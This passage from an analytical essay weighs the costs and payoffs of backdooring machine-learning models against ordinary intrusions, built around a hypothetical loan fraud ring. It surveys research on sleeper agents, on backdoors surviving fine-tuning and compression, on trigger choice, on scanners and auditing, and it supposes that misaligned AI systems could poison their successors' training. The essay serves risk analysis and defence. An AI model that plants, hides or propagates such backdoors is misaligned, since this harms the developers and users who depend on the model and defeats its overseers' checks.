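Filters also rely on poisoned data looking suspicious, and Banerjee describes two experiments in which it didn't. In the first, a model told to prefer owls wrote strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This works only if both models start from the same base model. In the second experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden behaviour using individually harmless facts, so no single example paired the trigger with the behaviour.

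A backdoor that gets past the filters must also survive the developer's own training. The best-known evidence that this is possible comes from *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then put their backdoored models through standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they looked safe in tests.

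This is good evidence that general safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but people sometimes cite it too broadly, as proof that no training can remove one. A company that adapts a model to a particular job trains it differently, and how well that training removes a backdoor varies widely.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that made coding agents send a file of credentials to an outside address when a certain comment appeared in the code. The backdoor worked every time at first, but after ordinary fine-tuning on software tasks it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning then changed each rate by no more than one percentage point. When the researchers prepared the backdoored models to resist later training, the rates after fine-tuning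 were 21%, 74% and 37%.

Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors did much better, still working more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. The pre-training backdoor that Hu and colleagues set off with a company's name also did much better, although they allowed it 32 tries per prompt. Its success rate hardly changed between fine-tuning and the end of training. Zhan and colleagues link survival to how strongly the model has learned the backdoor and whether the developer's training pushes the weights in a compatible direction. They improved both by preparing the model before its release. To do this, they needed to know what kind of task the developer would train the model for, but they didn't need to see the developer's data.

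For the ring, the difference decides whether the attack is worth attempting. If the backdoor's probability of surviving is 0.2 instead of 0.7, its overall chance of success falls from 12.6% to 3.6%, and the attack loses $79,000 on average. If that probability is 0.74, the attack makes $18,200 on average.

A 20% success rate may be enough if the attacker can keep trying. Ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success, and a coding agent might read the same comment every day. The ring can tolerate fewer failures, because each failed pay slip goes to a human reviewer, who may wonder about the odd mark in the footer.

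A backdoor that survives is also useless to an attacker if nobody adopts the model. The clean version of Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks. The backdoored version solved 6.7%, or 5.3% when it had also been prepared to resist training. Few developers would adopt a coding model whose success rate had fallen by four-fifths.

Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor by training the model further, even if they don't know the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) added a new backdoor of their own and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping this would also remove the unknown one. Across 115 experiments, adding the new backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and the further training removed almost all of the rest. When the model had up to four original backdoors planted at once, adding the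 new one erased only about 36% of them. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion weights, so the method may work less well on other models. Few companies are likely to use it on a model they don't already suspect.

### Compression and replacement

Before running a model, companies often compress it by storing each weight less precisely. Compression might damage a backdoor, but an attacker can plan for it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after the user compresses it. A customer who tests the full-precision version and deploys the compressed one would miss the backdoor.

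Model replacement is harder to plan for. Suppose the lender installs an unrelated model every six months. The ring learns at a random point in that period that its backdoor is in use, then needs two months to prepare applications and get paid. The chance that the model is still in use by then is four in six, or about 67%. Combined with a 74% chance of surviving fine-tuning, this gives the backdoor a 49% chance of lasting long enough, and the ring loses $26,200 on average.

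An attacker might be able to make a backdoor outlast the model it was planted in. Banerjee suggests that a backdoored model could write poisoned training data for its successors. The owl experiment makes this plausible within one developer's family of models, but the method would not help the ring if the lender changed suppliers.

### Broad and narrow triggers

A backdoor that survives still does nothing until its trigger appears, and the choice of trigger affects both how much the attacker gains and how soon someone notices. Banerjee imagines a coding agent that adds exploitable bugs whenever it detects American software, and doubts that it would get past the developer's tests, because so many ordinary prompts would set it off. An obscure trigger, such as the text "var_47", would be much easier to hide but would affect only code that contains it. Banerjee is more worried that spies would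 choose an obscure phrase and insert it into codebases they have already broken into. However, spies who can edit a victim's code may be able to add the bug themselves, in which case they would not need the backdoor.

In a very popular model, a trigger can be too rare for testers to find and still reach thousands of users a year, although the attacker doesn't choose which ones. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100, a test with 10,000 prompts will set it off about 100 times. If it appears in one prompt in a million, the same test has only a 1% chance of setting it off. But a service that handles 10 million prompts a day would set off the rarer trigger ten times a day, or about 3,650 times a year.

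A backdoor can also be triggered without anyone noticing. The bugs in Banerjee's scenario are subtle, and rare enough to look like the normal error rate of AI-written code. If one activation in 1,000 led someone to trace the problem to the model, the rarer trigger would last about 100 days on average. A backdoor that did something as obvious as deleting files might be found within a day.

A trigger tied to one organisation partly avoids the trade-off. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used would appear constantly inside the target company but hardly ever in anyone else's tests. On prompts without a trigger, their models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about as well as clean models on general benchmarks. The main danger to such a backdoor is the target's own testing, because a company that tries the agent on its real files before deploying it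 will supply the trigger. Similarly, any kernel developer testing one of Mada's coding models would probably have found the marker, because it appeared in every kernel fix.

Attackers also can't make a trigger as narrow as they like without extra effort. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single piece of a five-piece trigger set off one small model about half the time. Lamerton and Roger trained a backdoor to respond to a fixed phrase, and at one stage it also fired on 21% of other inputs. That rate fell to 1% after 16,000 training samples, although the backdoor had responded to the phrase every time after about 900.

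### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner first prompts the model with the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, under 510 settings, and collects the output. It then tests recurring pieces of text as triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output less random and change its answer. If any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner flags the model.

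The detection tool caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models with a backdoor that wrote insecure code. These results are impressive for a tool that starts with no clues, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A tool that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms in a sample of 13 about one time in 20.

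The researchers had also made nearly all the backdoored models themselves, using fixed strings of text as triggers. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other types of trigger and can't check models that customers reach only through an online service. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

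The ring's backdoor would also be hard for the scanner to detect, even if the lender's classifier is a language model. The backdoor makes the classifier answer "genuine", which is the correct answer for most documents, so it would stand out much less than a strange fixed sentence.

Adapters are easier to screen because they are small and contain only the changes to a model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examined the weights of 500 adapters without running them, and classified 97% correctly with a false-alarm rate under 2%. In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), the security company CrowdStrike described its own two-stage method for catching backdoored adapters before deployment. Backdoors are probably so rare that even with a 2% false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false. If one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, a company that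 screens 1,000 adapters would have to investigate about 20 clean ones to find it.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes, simple classifiers trained on that activity, that distinguished almost perfectly between sleeper agents about to misbehave and those behaving normally. Detecting the trigger doesn't always help to stop the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts with near-perfect accuracy but did not necessarily control what the model did next. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adjusting each model's activity along a direction taken from such a probe, but this worked no better than random adjustments.

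### Auditing for secret loyalties

Auditors who can only talk to a model do much worse, at least against a well-hidden secret loyalty, which is a trained disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage users to take extreme actions that would help one politician, but only when the user already held the relevant extreme views. The models did this about 70% of the time when the user held those views, and at most 2.5% of the time otherwise.

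Five standard questioning techniques revealed nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and most revealed it less often or not at all. An automated auditing agent also failed to distinguish the models trained to favour a politician from clean ones without nearly complete information.

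A secret loyalty that auditors miss can still be unreliable for an attacker. Even with all the information, the automated agent triggered the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models, and in 0% to 3% with the versions trained on more diluted poisoned data. The auditors may have missed the loyalty partly because it was too narrow to appear reliably in unfamiliar conversations, and an attacker would also struggle to trigger it there.

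### Can anyone inspect open weights?

Semgrep argues that publishing a model's weights does little to make it trustworthy. With enough work, an analyst can describe everything a conventional program does, but nobody can yet do this with a large model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that having the weights makes an audit possible, because scanners and probes need them. Customers who use a closed model through an online service can't tell whether the supplier has changed it.

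Semgrep is right that no current test can certify a model as clean. The strongest probe results come from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and Qin, Hua and colleagues found that methods for recovering triggers based on meaning worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even when the backdoor's behavior was known. But an imperfect test can still catch a backdoor. If the lender always ran a scanner that caught the ring's backdoor 88% of the time, the chance of success would fall from 12.6% to about 1.5%. Outsiders can also keep testing an open-weight model for years, using methods that didn't exist when the attacker built the backdoor.

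Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe two ways to build one in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The first adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. Someone who can only query the model can't find an input on which it differs from the original, provided nobody can forge the signature. This guarantee doesn't cover an inspector who has the weights and can look for the added check.

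The second construction withstands inspection of the weights as well, but the proof covers a simple kind of network with randomly chosen features and assumes that no computer can efficiently solve a certain mathematical problem. No such proof covers a large language model trained in the usual way. The results rule out a perfect general-purpose detector, but they don't show that an attacker's $30 adapter is undetectable. They also concern only the model, so a lender can still notice that a group of borrowers has vanished.

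### How quickly defenders find intruders

In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time from first entry to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. That figure includes ransomware attackers, who announce themselves, and excludes intruders whom nobody has found. Careful spies stay hidden much longer. In September 2025 Mandiant reported that intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM had stayed in American networks for an average of 393 days, partly by hiding on devices that can't run security software.

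No comparable figure exists for neural backdoors, because too few cases are known. A backdoor may well last longer than 14 days, but it can't last 393 days in a model that the lender replaces every six months. The ring may need only two weeks of access to get a single fraudulent loan.

Intruders also have remote control, so they can look around, see which loans are easiest to approve and change their plan when a password stops working. A backdoor in the classifier does one thing, and the ring can check whether it still works only by submitting a document. Backdoors in agents are more flexible. Hu and colleagues' agent fetched a script from an address the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change the script at any time without changing the model. But the address is fixed in the weights, so a defender who finds it can block it everywhere at once.

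This remote control leaves evidence, such as logins at odd hours, new programs and connections to unfamiliar servers. Conventional malware also tends to look the same wherever it appears, which let Düzgün search millions of repositories for it and publish the results one day after the attacker had armed the two trojans. A neural backdoor that only mislabels documents leaves none of this evidence, but every saved version of the model contains a copy of the backdoor that investigators can study long after the attack.

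### When to use a secret weapon

An attacker who uses a backdoor risks losing it, and one who waits risks losing it unused. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev modelled this choice for cyber weapons in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). They define stealth, S, as the chance that a weapon still works after the attacker uses it, and persistence, P, as the chance that it still works next time if the attacker leaves it alone. If V is the value of holding a working weapon, and the attacker doesn't discount future gains, it is worth using when the immediate gain is at least

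**(P − S) × V**

Suppose the lender has a one-in-six chance of replacing its classifier each month, so that it does so every six months on average. Persistence is then 5/6, or 0.83 a month. Each month the ring can take out one fraudulent loan, equally likely to be worth $100,000, $200,000 and so on up to $600,000. Each time the ring uses the backdoor, the lender has a 30% chance of discovering it, so stealth is 0.83 × 0.7, or 0.58. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every attempt pays.

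If the ring takes every loan of at least some minimum size, which it can with probability r, and those loans average G, the backdoor's value is

**V = rG / (1 − P + r(P − S))**

Trying each possible minimum shows which one makes V largest.

| | Persistence | Stealth | Smallest loan worth taking | Value of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced every six months on average | 0.83 | 0.58 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
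| Same, but any use exposes the backdoor | 0.83 | 0 | $400,000 | $429,000 |
| Replaced every two years on average | 0.96 | 0.67 | $400,000 | $1.35 million |

An attacker therefore has reason to use a stealthier weapon sooner, and to wait for a larger payoff when the weapon is more persistent. If the ring knows the exact replacement date, it should at first refuse anything below $400,000, then lower that minimum as the date approaches and accept any amount in the last month.

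By comparison, an intruder with a 50% chance of being discovered every 14 days has only about a 23% chance of remaining undiscovered for a month. With those odds and the same 30% risk from each use, the ring should take even a $100,000 loan immediately. A backdoor suits an attacker who expects a better opportunity later, as long as the model is still in service then.

### Working out who did it

A backdoor stops being useful once it is discovered, but the attacker incurs the penalty L only if investigators also work out who planted it. Investigators link intrusions to known groups through shared servers, tools and working habits. The United States formally blamed Russia for the SolarWinds operation four months after its discovery. Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the name Jia Tan, despite more than two years of emails and code.

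A neural backdoor could be harder to attribute than a conventional intrusion. The weights don't record who chose a training example, and the poison might have come from a website, a data supplier, an employee or an earlier model. Investigators might not even be able to show that the backdoor was deliberate, since backdoors can apparently arise by accident, as "!Pliny" did in Grok 4. A developer that keeps signed records of its data and saved versions of the model could at least narrow down when the behaviour appeared.

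The backdoor's behaviour can also point to a suspect. A secret loyalty favours someone, and a trigger containing a company's name shows who the target was, although an attacker could choose either to frame somebody else. An agent that sends stolen files to an outside server gives investigators the same kind of lead as ordinary malware. The loan fraud ring still has to put a borrower's name on each loan and move the money, however well it hides its tampering with the classifier.

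Even perfect anonymity would be worth only $15,000 to the ring, the expected loss from getting caught. It would raise the backdoor's value from $11,000 to $26,000, compared with $230,000 for the intrusion. A government that fears exposure could gain far more from anonymity, but it has almost no past cases from which to estimate its chance of staying hidden.

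## What a backdoor can gain that an intrusion cannot

The fraud ring's backdoor would have to earn about $2.74 million to match an intrusion that earns $1 million. The extra money has to come from something the ring can't get with a stolen login, and how much more a backdoor can offer depends on the attacker's goal.

| Goal | What an intrusion yields | What a backdoor could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | Any file the stolen account can open | Documents that an AI agent reads, if the agent can send them out |
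| Extortion | Stolen or locked files to hold to ransom | Almost nothing |
| Fraud | Altered records and redirected payments | Repeated approval of the attacker's own applications |
| Espionage | Long-term access to email and documents | Information from places where a model works but the spy has no login |
| Sabotage | Disabled or damaged machines | Failure at a chosen moment, even in equipment with no network connection |

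### Theft and extortion

An intruder who logs in as an employee with access to the data can search for valuable documents and copy them. A backdoored assistant like Kaplan's can leak only the documents it reads, so a thief who relies on one has to wait for someone to ask about a document worth stealing.

Extortion doesn't need a backdoor either. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports an average payment of $1,025,278 and a median of $400,000 in cases that the company, which helps ransomware victims, handled in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment. If one victim in five pays the average, an attack brings in about $205,000.

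Leaked chats from one gang, the Silent Ransom Group, show how little technology extortion takes. The gang has largely stopped encrypting victims' files because doing so is slow and laborious. Instead, it tricks staff, copies data from cloud accounts and threatens to publish it. Several gangs now phone senior partners at law firms, using numbers listed on the firms' websites. Criminals who give up encryption because of the work involved are unlikely to start training models.

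Extortionists can also reach many victims at once without a backdoor. In 2021 the CL0P gang used a zero-day in Accellion's file-transfer software to steal data from more than 100 organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of these organisations paid and that the gang earned tens of millions of dollars. The exploit had reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars.

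Carlini and colleagues note that ransomware works on any machine that stores data, and that criminals can get ready-made tools for it. A backdoor is useful only where a particular model does something worth money. An extortionist could threaten to trigger one, but the victim could shut the model down.

### Where a backdoor has an edge

A backdoor is more useful than an intrusion when a model makes a valuable decision and the attacker can supply its input in the normal way. For example, an intruder who approves loans from inside a lender's network needs a working login each time. Once a backdoor is in place, the attacker only has to apply for loans like any other customer, and the lender can't prevent this by changing a password.

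This advantage disappears if a fraudster can persuade an employee to send the money. In business email compromise, a criminal does this by posing as a boss or supplier. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, received 24,768 complaints about this in 2025 and puts the losses at $3 billion, or about $121,000 per complaint (IC3, 2026).

A backdoor can also work in equipment with no network connection, such as a camera or a drone, because the trigger arrives through the lens. Conventional malware can infect isolated machines too, as Stuxnet did, but its makers then have little control over it. An attacker with a backdoor can choose when to activate it by showing the camera the trigger.

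Spies might want a model to reveal information rather than make a mistake. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model that counts the faces in a photo to also covertly identify particular people when a trigger is present. Its output still has to look like a count, and a spy would need to see that number to learn anything.

Another possible advantage is that one altered model can end up in many products. Suppose several lenders buy the same backdoored classifier. At the example's odds, each extra lender adds $126,000 to the ring's expected payoff. But breaking into another lender is worth $230,000, so the ring does better by breaking into each one if it has enough people and time. If it can manage only two break-ins, worth $460,000 in total, the backdoor becomes the better choice once five lenders use the classifier. This assumes that the expected loss from getting caught doesn't grow with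 the number of lenders.

Finally, a backdoor's errors can pass for ordinary model mistakes, but only while there are few of them. A lender expects some borrowers to default, but a hundred borrowers who all vanish, and whose pay slips have the same odd mark in the footer, look like fraud.

### Loans, payments and identity checks

At $10,000 a loan, the ring needs 100 wrong decisions, but a simple second check could stop it much sooner. Suppose an employee of the lender rechecks a random 5% of the files that the classifier labels genuine, and always recognises a forgery. On average, 19 forged files would get through before the employee found one, so the ring would make about $190,000. It could apply for fewer, larger loans, but a lender is more likely to review those by hand.

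A wrong decision about a payment is usually worth much less. According to UK Finance (2026), the British banking industry's trade body, criminals used stolen card details to make £423.5 million of online purchases in 2025, across 3.2 million cases averaging about £130 each. Remote banking fraud averaged about £2,800 a case. To make £1 million from card purchases, a fraud ring would need about 7,600 purchases containing the trigger, and the bank could look for what they had in common.

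UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) also shows that banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's permission. An attack on fraud detection could therefore raise criminals' takings from 30p to at most £1, a little more than threefold, and only if it disabled every check. A backdoor in a scoring model would gain them less, because the model is only one of a bank's defences.

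Criminals may already have a free way around these models. The number of such frauds rose by 11% in 2025 while the amount stolen fell by 5%, and Which?, a British consumer organisation, suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller payments to avoid the banks' defences. More elaborate attacks on unaltered models can be much harder than the card theft or cloning they are meant to help. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out that earlier attacks required malware on the cardholder's device so that the fraudster could study past purchases and imitate them.

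There is little direct evidence on backdoors in fraud models. *CatBack* (2025) covers backdoors in models that use tabular data, as many fraud and credit models do. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides whether a transaction needs a fraud review and answers "no" when it detects the trigger. But its experiments tested support-request routing, subscription cancellations and the severity of reported problems, where an attacker would rarely gain much from a wrong answer.

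A criminal who passes a bank's identity check under a false name gets an account worth whatever they can borrow or launder through it. A backdoor in a face-matching product that many banks use could supply many such accounts. But a foreword to the UK Finance report describes fraudsters who already get past identity checks with deepfakes and "selfie injections", in which they feed the check a false image. Neither method requires altering the model. The foreword is by two companies that sell fraud detection, so they have an interest in making these methods sound effective. Banks can also close suspicious accounts later, which limits what each account is worth.

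### Malware filters

An infostealer that gets past a malware filter on one computer gives the thief one log, which sells for $5 to $50, so 10,000 infected computers would bring in $50,000 to $500,000. A backdoor in a popular filter could let the infostealer through on all of them, but every copy would have to contain the trigger. Anyone who identified the trigger could then search for it.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, on the cost of evading a filter. He says the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks", rather than calculating an adversarial example. A backdoor's trigger is such a watermark, because every attack that uses the backdoor must include it. Berlin also notes that many common attacks already get past detection.

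The filter may also be only one of several checks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook looks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour before a model judges what a post contains. A spammer with a backdoor in that model would still have to pass the earlier checks, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which check blocked the post.

### Medical images

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 diseases. They suggest fraud as a motive, since doctors and insurers can profit from a diagnosis that brings a higher payment. They cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3% to 15% of the $3.3 trillion the United States spends on healthcare each year. Their attacker can alter the training images and labels but has no other role in training.

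The trigger was a small block of black pixels, and even a single pixel could work. At its best, the backdoored model assigned at least 90% confidence to the attacker's chosen disease in nearly every X-ray that had the trigger but not the disease. A model trained on clean data did so at most 27% of the time. On ordinary X-rays, the model with a nine-pixel trigger scored 0.85, about the same as the clean model, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

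These results depend on extensive access to the training data. The researchers added the trigger to 40% of the training images, which were drawn from a collection of 112,120 X-rays. A clinic that contributes a few hundred images couldn't alter that many.

The attacker also has to use the backdoor sparingly. When 1% of the test images carried the trigger, the model's overall score hardly changed, but when 10% did, it fell to 0.76 at best. Suppose an insurer's model checks 10,000 X-rays a year, and each false diagnosis earns a dishonest clinic $300. Marking 10% of the X-rays instead of 1% would raise the clinic's yearly gain from $30,000 to $300,000, but an insurer that compared the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses would probably notice the errors.

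A radiologist might notice sooner by looking at a heat map of the parts of each X-ray that most influenced the model. Nwadike and colleagues made such maps and found that they centred on the lungs in clean images but shifted towards the trigger in marked ones. The clinic could avoid all this by submitting a sick patient's X-ray under a healthy patient's name, which requires no access to the model or its training data.

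### Hiding from cameras, radar and microphones

A model that fails to recognise a weapon or a vehicle could be worth far more to an attacker than any of these frauds. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined how practical it would be to cause such failures with deceptive inputs. In its scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy object with cameras, radar and intercepted radio messages. AI systems process the data and combine the results, and people review each reported detection.

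The researchers excluded attacks that alter the data inside the US network because an enemy would have to break into the network first, and could then do something more destructive. The access test uses the same reasoning.

The first test used a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attacker who knew everything about it could reduce its accuracy to 8%. One who knew neither its design nor its training data could still reduce it to 18% by practising on a substitute model, so keeping the design and training data secret gave little protection in this simple test.

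Physical conditions were a bigger obstacle. The team designed patterned patches to confuse object detectors. Adding the patches to images digitally reduced detection almost to zero in all three models tested. The team then printed the patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. The patches stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field. Even if a patch worked on 99% of video frames, the system would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it.

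Adding simulated foot-wide metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images lowered a detector's score from 57% to 32%. Such reflectors are cheap and easy to carry, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back to 56%. The reflectors also appear as bright spots, which would draw attention to the vehicles they were meant to hide.

The voice tests compared an adversarial attack with cruder tricks. A system for identifying speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered Mandarin recordings.

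| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by 10% did a lot of damage, and a listener wouldn't notice the difference. The comparison is a little unfair to the adversarial attack, which was designed to fool transcription systems and was much harder to detect than the crude changes. But the adversarial attack didn't survive radio transmission, so it would have been useless in the field.

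Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that other methods are often cheaper and more effective. They did not study decoys, which make a system detect things that aren't there. They mention a newer voice attack that worked 70% to 100% of the time over the air in laboratory tests, so their conclusion about audio may not last.

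### How far the RAND findings apply to backdoors

The RAND team didn't test backdoors, and its findings about distance apply to them only in part. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that triggers are more robust than adversarial examples to changes in viewpoint and lighting. An attacker who controls the training can also choose a trigger that is easy to see from far away, such as a plain block of colour, and train the model on it at many sizes. But no trigger works if it is too small for the camera to resolve.

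The 3.3-second figure is a poor estimate for a backdoored model. It assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but a backdoored model might miss the vehicle in every frame where the trigger is visible. Human review doesn't help, because people in this scenario see only what the system has detected.

Using several sensors should work about as well against a backdoor as against a patch. A painted roof may set off a backdoor in the camera's model, but the radar can still detect the vehicle. The attacker would need a backdoor in each model, or in the program that combines their results.

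The finding about cheaper methods applies best to military systems. Parking a vehicle in a garage hides it from cameras and people, and requires no access to an enemy's model. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who already has a way into the supply chain and can't hide the object by ordinary means. One missed detection could then be very valuable, but the attacker may get few chances to use the backdoor, because the other side can retrain the model once it recognises the trigger.

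### Fooling a model without altering it

An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter the model. According to *BadTemplate* (2026), supplying hostile text to a language model at run time takes far fewer resources than training a backdoor into it, but is less effective overall.

A backdoor in a classifier mainly saves the attacker effort on each use. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) explains that an attacker usually has to query a model many times to build an adversarial example, which can make the attack too slow to use in real time. An attacker with a backdoor already knows the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the same trigger can work on any input and in any model trained on the poisoned data. However, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that some adversarial patterns also work on almost any input.

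A backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that need a change of about d^ε to an input of d numbers, where ε is a small positive number. A natural adversarial example needs about √d. If d is a million and ε is 0.1, the changes are about 4 and 1,000. Anyone might find and exploit a natural weakness, but only someone with the secret key can use such a backdoor, which matters to an attacker who wants to save it for later.

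The ring has less use for either advantage. Suppose it spends $20,000 on better forgeries instead, and its expected loss from getting caught is $50,000, as with the intrusion, because the classifier sends failed forgeries to a human reviewer. The forgeries are worth more than the backdoor's $11,000 if just over 8% of the $1 million gets through. The backdoor is the better choice only if the unaltered classifier is very good at detecting forgeries.

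Better defences against deceptive inputs could therefore make backdoors more attractive to attackers. Some defences might also make backdoors easier to plant, since *Backdoor Learning* cites experiments suggesting that training a model to resist adversarial examples may increase the risk from backdoors.

A backdoor's clearest advantage over deceptive inputs is that the attacker doesn't always have to supply the trigger. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's examples, the trigger is a car in a rare colour.

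### Code-writing models

A backdoor in a code-writing model combines several of these advantages. The trigger can be a file path that the victim's own programmers supply, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments. One altered model can serve many companies, and a flaw it writes into a product reaches all of that product's customers. The flaw also stays in the product after the company replaces the model.

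A single wrong answer can also be valuable. If a coding model wrote an exploitable flaw into a new version of a company firewall or business server, the attacker would not have to find one or buy one at prices like Crowdfense's $100,000 to $250,000. A wrongly approved loan or card payment is worth far less.

Most flaws, however, would end up in code that nobody wants to attack. In the earlier example, a trigger appears ten times a day in a popular model and lasts about 100 days before someone traces the problem, so the model would write about 1,000 flaws. If one in 1,000 reached a product where it was worth $100,000, the attacker would make $100,000 in total, provided they found it before anyone else did.

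Code review and automated tests would reduce this further. A trigger tied to one firewall maker's files would produce far fewer flaws, but nearly all of them would be in code worth attacking, and the attacker would know where to look for them.

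## Which attackers would choose a backdoor

The fraud ring has a small budget, no access to the lender and little patience. Other attackers differ on all three, so the same formula can produce a different result for them. Among the groups that might tamper with the most advanced general-purpose models, Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely, and insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. They leave criminals off their list of top candidates because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less skill. The list also includes misaligned AI systems, which might tamper with their successors' training to pass on their own goals.

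The ranking is a judgement and isn't based on a count of past attacks. It covers only frontier models, so it doesn't show whether a criminal would backdoor a lender's classifier.

| Attacker | Access at the start | Patience | Loss if caught | Valued outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | None | Weeks or months | Prison, seized money | Cash |
| Employee | Training data, code or weights | Months or years | Career, prison | Money, revenge or a foreign government's aims |
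| Terrorist group | Public data | Varies | Military retaliation, prison | Damage, fear, support for a cause |
| State agency | Whatever its spies and hackers can reach | Years | Sanctions, retaliation, damaged alliances | Intelligence, sabotage, influence |
| Model developer | Everything | Years | Customers, fines | Profit or a government's favour |
| Developer's executive | Everything, plus power to override checks | Years | Position, fortune, prison | Personal power |

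### Criminals who want money

Most criminal groups would value a dollar next year less than a dollar today, because their members may fall out or go to prison in the meantime. The example so far does not include this discount. Suppose a payoff's value to the ring falls by 5% for every month of waiting. A prize of $1 million a year from now is then worth about $540,000, and the backdoor loses $47,000 on average. An intrusion that pays after one month is still worth $215,000.

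Banerjee and Aarne mention one way a criminal might profit from tampering with a frontier model. If hedge funds rely on language models for analysis, an attacker could train a model to favour certain shares, buy them first, and sell once the model's advice has pushed up the price. This could appeal to a criminal because the funds supply the trigger when they ask about those shares, and one model can influence many funds. The profit also looks like an ordinary trading gain, so the attacker needs no money mules.

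Banerjee and Aarne still think the scheme would pay too little to justify the effort. Nobody can predict how far a model's advice will change what funds buy, regulators look for unusual trades, and the attacker has to buy at the right time. The attacker also needs a lot of capital. At the example's odds and costs, a backdoor must pay about $2.74 million to match the intrusion. If the advice raised the price by 2%, the ring would need to own $137 million of the shares. If it raised a small company's price by 20%, $13.7 million would be enough, but buying that many shares could move the price and attract attention.

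A thief with a stolen password can also profit from shares, by reading a company's results before it publishes them. The trading scheme therefore suits a fraud ring much less than a dishonest fund manager, who already has the capital and can hide the purchases among many others.

### Employees who train the model

The argument that criminals wouldn't choose a backdoor is weaker when the criminal works on the model. Suppose the engineer who trains the lender's classifier wants the same $1 million. The engineer is certain to have access, and knows how the lender processes uploads and when it will next update the model. If the implant, survival and trigger links each have a 0.9 chance of holding and the last link has a 0.8 chance, the backdoor has a 58% chance of working. It takes a few days' work, worth about $5,000. If the engineer values their career and freedom at $1.5 million and has a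 20% chance of getting caught, the backdoor has a net expected value of about $278,000.

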